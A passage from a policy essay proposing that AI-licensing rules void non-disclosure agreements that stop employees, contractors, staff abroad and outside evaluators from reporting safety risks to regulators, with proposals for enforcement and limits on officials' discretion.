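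For people who have already signed, point 4 voids only the bad clause, so they wouldn't lose the whole settlement as Joseph Macktal did.

The last common objection is that no regulator would shut down a leading AI company over a severance form. That's true, and the NRC has the same difficulty, but a licensing regulator could take smaller steps, such as refusing to process an application until the company corrects its forms. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a ten-day delay would cost the company $100 million, more than five times the SEC's largest penalty for wording alone. The company could avoid that cost by submitting compliant forms at the start.

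After that, the regulator could fine the company for each agreement and each month it remained uncorrected, then fine the executive who signed a false certificate. Suspending the licence would make sense only if the company knowingly used its contracts to hide a danger, and the contracts would then be part of a much larger case.

Some current proposals wouldn't allow even a short delay. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. A badly worded NDA could never meet that test, so a condition under such a law would have to be enforced through fines.

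Officials could also abuse a power to delay, which worries me more than a regulator that is too timid. An official who wanted to hurt a company could hold up a launch because an old template was missing a carve-out. The Center for American Progress notes that the Trump administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since February while also controlling the release of its models.

The best protection is to leave officials little discretion. The regulator should publish approved wording, as the FCA does for banks, and treat any company that uses it as compliant. A company with a faulty form should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to correct it before any licensing delay begins, and be able to challenge a delay quickly in court.

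### Contractors, past agreements, staff abroad and evaluators

Contractors should have the same protection as employees. AI companies often use them to test models, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act already treats contractors and consultants as employees under its immunity and notice provisions. The NRC can penalize a nuclear contractor directly, so the licence holder does not have to check every supplier's personnel files. An AI rule could work the same way if it covered only contractors with access to licensed models or their test results, which would leave out suppliers such as caterers.

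The condition should also apply to agreements that people signed before it took effect. Otherwise it would miss most former staff, who are deterred mainly by their contracts because they can no longer be dismissed. Companies may call this unfair, but it would limit only what they can do from now on, and they would keep their protection against disclosures to competitors or the press.

People who have already signed such agreements need a notice in plain language. Whistleblower Network News reports that the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers wanted companies to tell current and former staff that improper NDAs "are void and will not be enforced". The regulator should send the notice itself where it can, as the NRC did, using addresses from the company.

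Declaring a clause void protects staff abroad less reliably, because a court in London or Singapore may apply its own law to the contract. Forbidding the clause works better for them. The regulator can make a licence holder promise that neither it nor its subsidiaries will enforce such a term anywhere, and can penalize the parent company at home if one of them does. Such a promise doesn't protect staff from being fired for reporting. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court in New York held that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation didn't cover a Taiwanese employee who worked abroad for a German company. Congress would therefore have to state explicitly that the AI law's ban on retaliation applies overseas.

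An engineer in Dublin may also want to call the EU's AI Office instead of an American agency. Point 1 allows this because the AI Office is a public authority that can deal with the problem. The exception should be information that US law forbids her to export. She could describe that information to the licensing authority and leave the two governments to share it.

One problem with outside evaluators is whether a company's staff may speak to them. OpenAI's dispute with three researchers, one of whom was METR's technical contact, shows how unclear this can be, even though Altman had said in September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. A register like the one in Anthropic's draft would help. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and employees could look up whether an organization was on the list. The model condition should protect honest answers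 to a registered evaluator about the subjects the company has engaged it to examine. The company's own policies would still govern conversations with other safety groups.

The second problem is whether evaluators may speak to the regulator, since they usually sign NDAs too. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. That duty should override an NDA, but it doesn't clearly cover a lesser danger, or a junior tester whose employer decides that the risk isn't imminent. The model condition would let that tester report the risk herself.

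The draft would also let AI companies pay their evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator that hopes for next year's contract may still be reluctant to embarrass its client. Staff therefore need to be able to report directly to the regulator, even at a company with a good evaluator.
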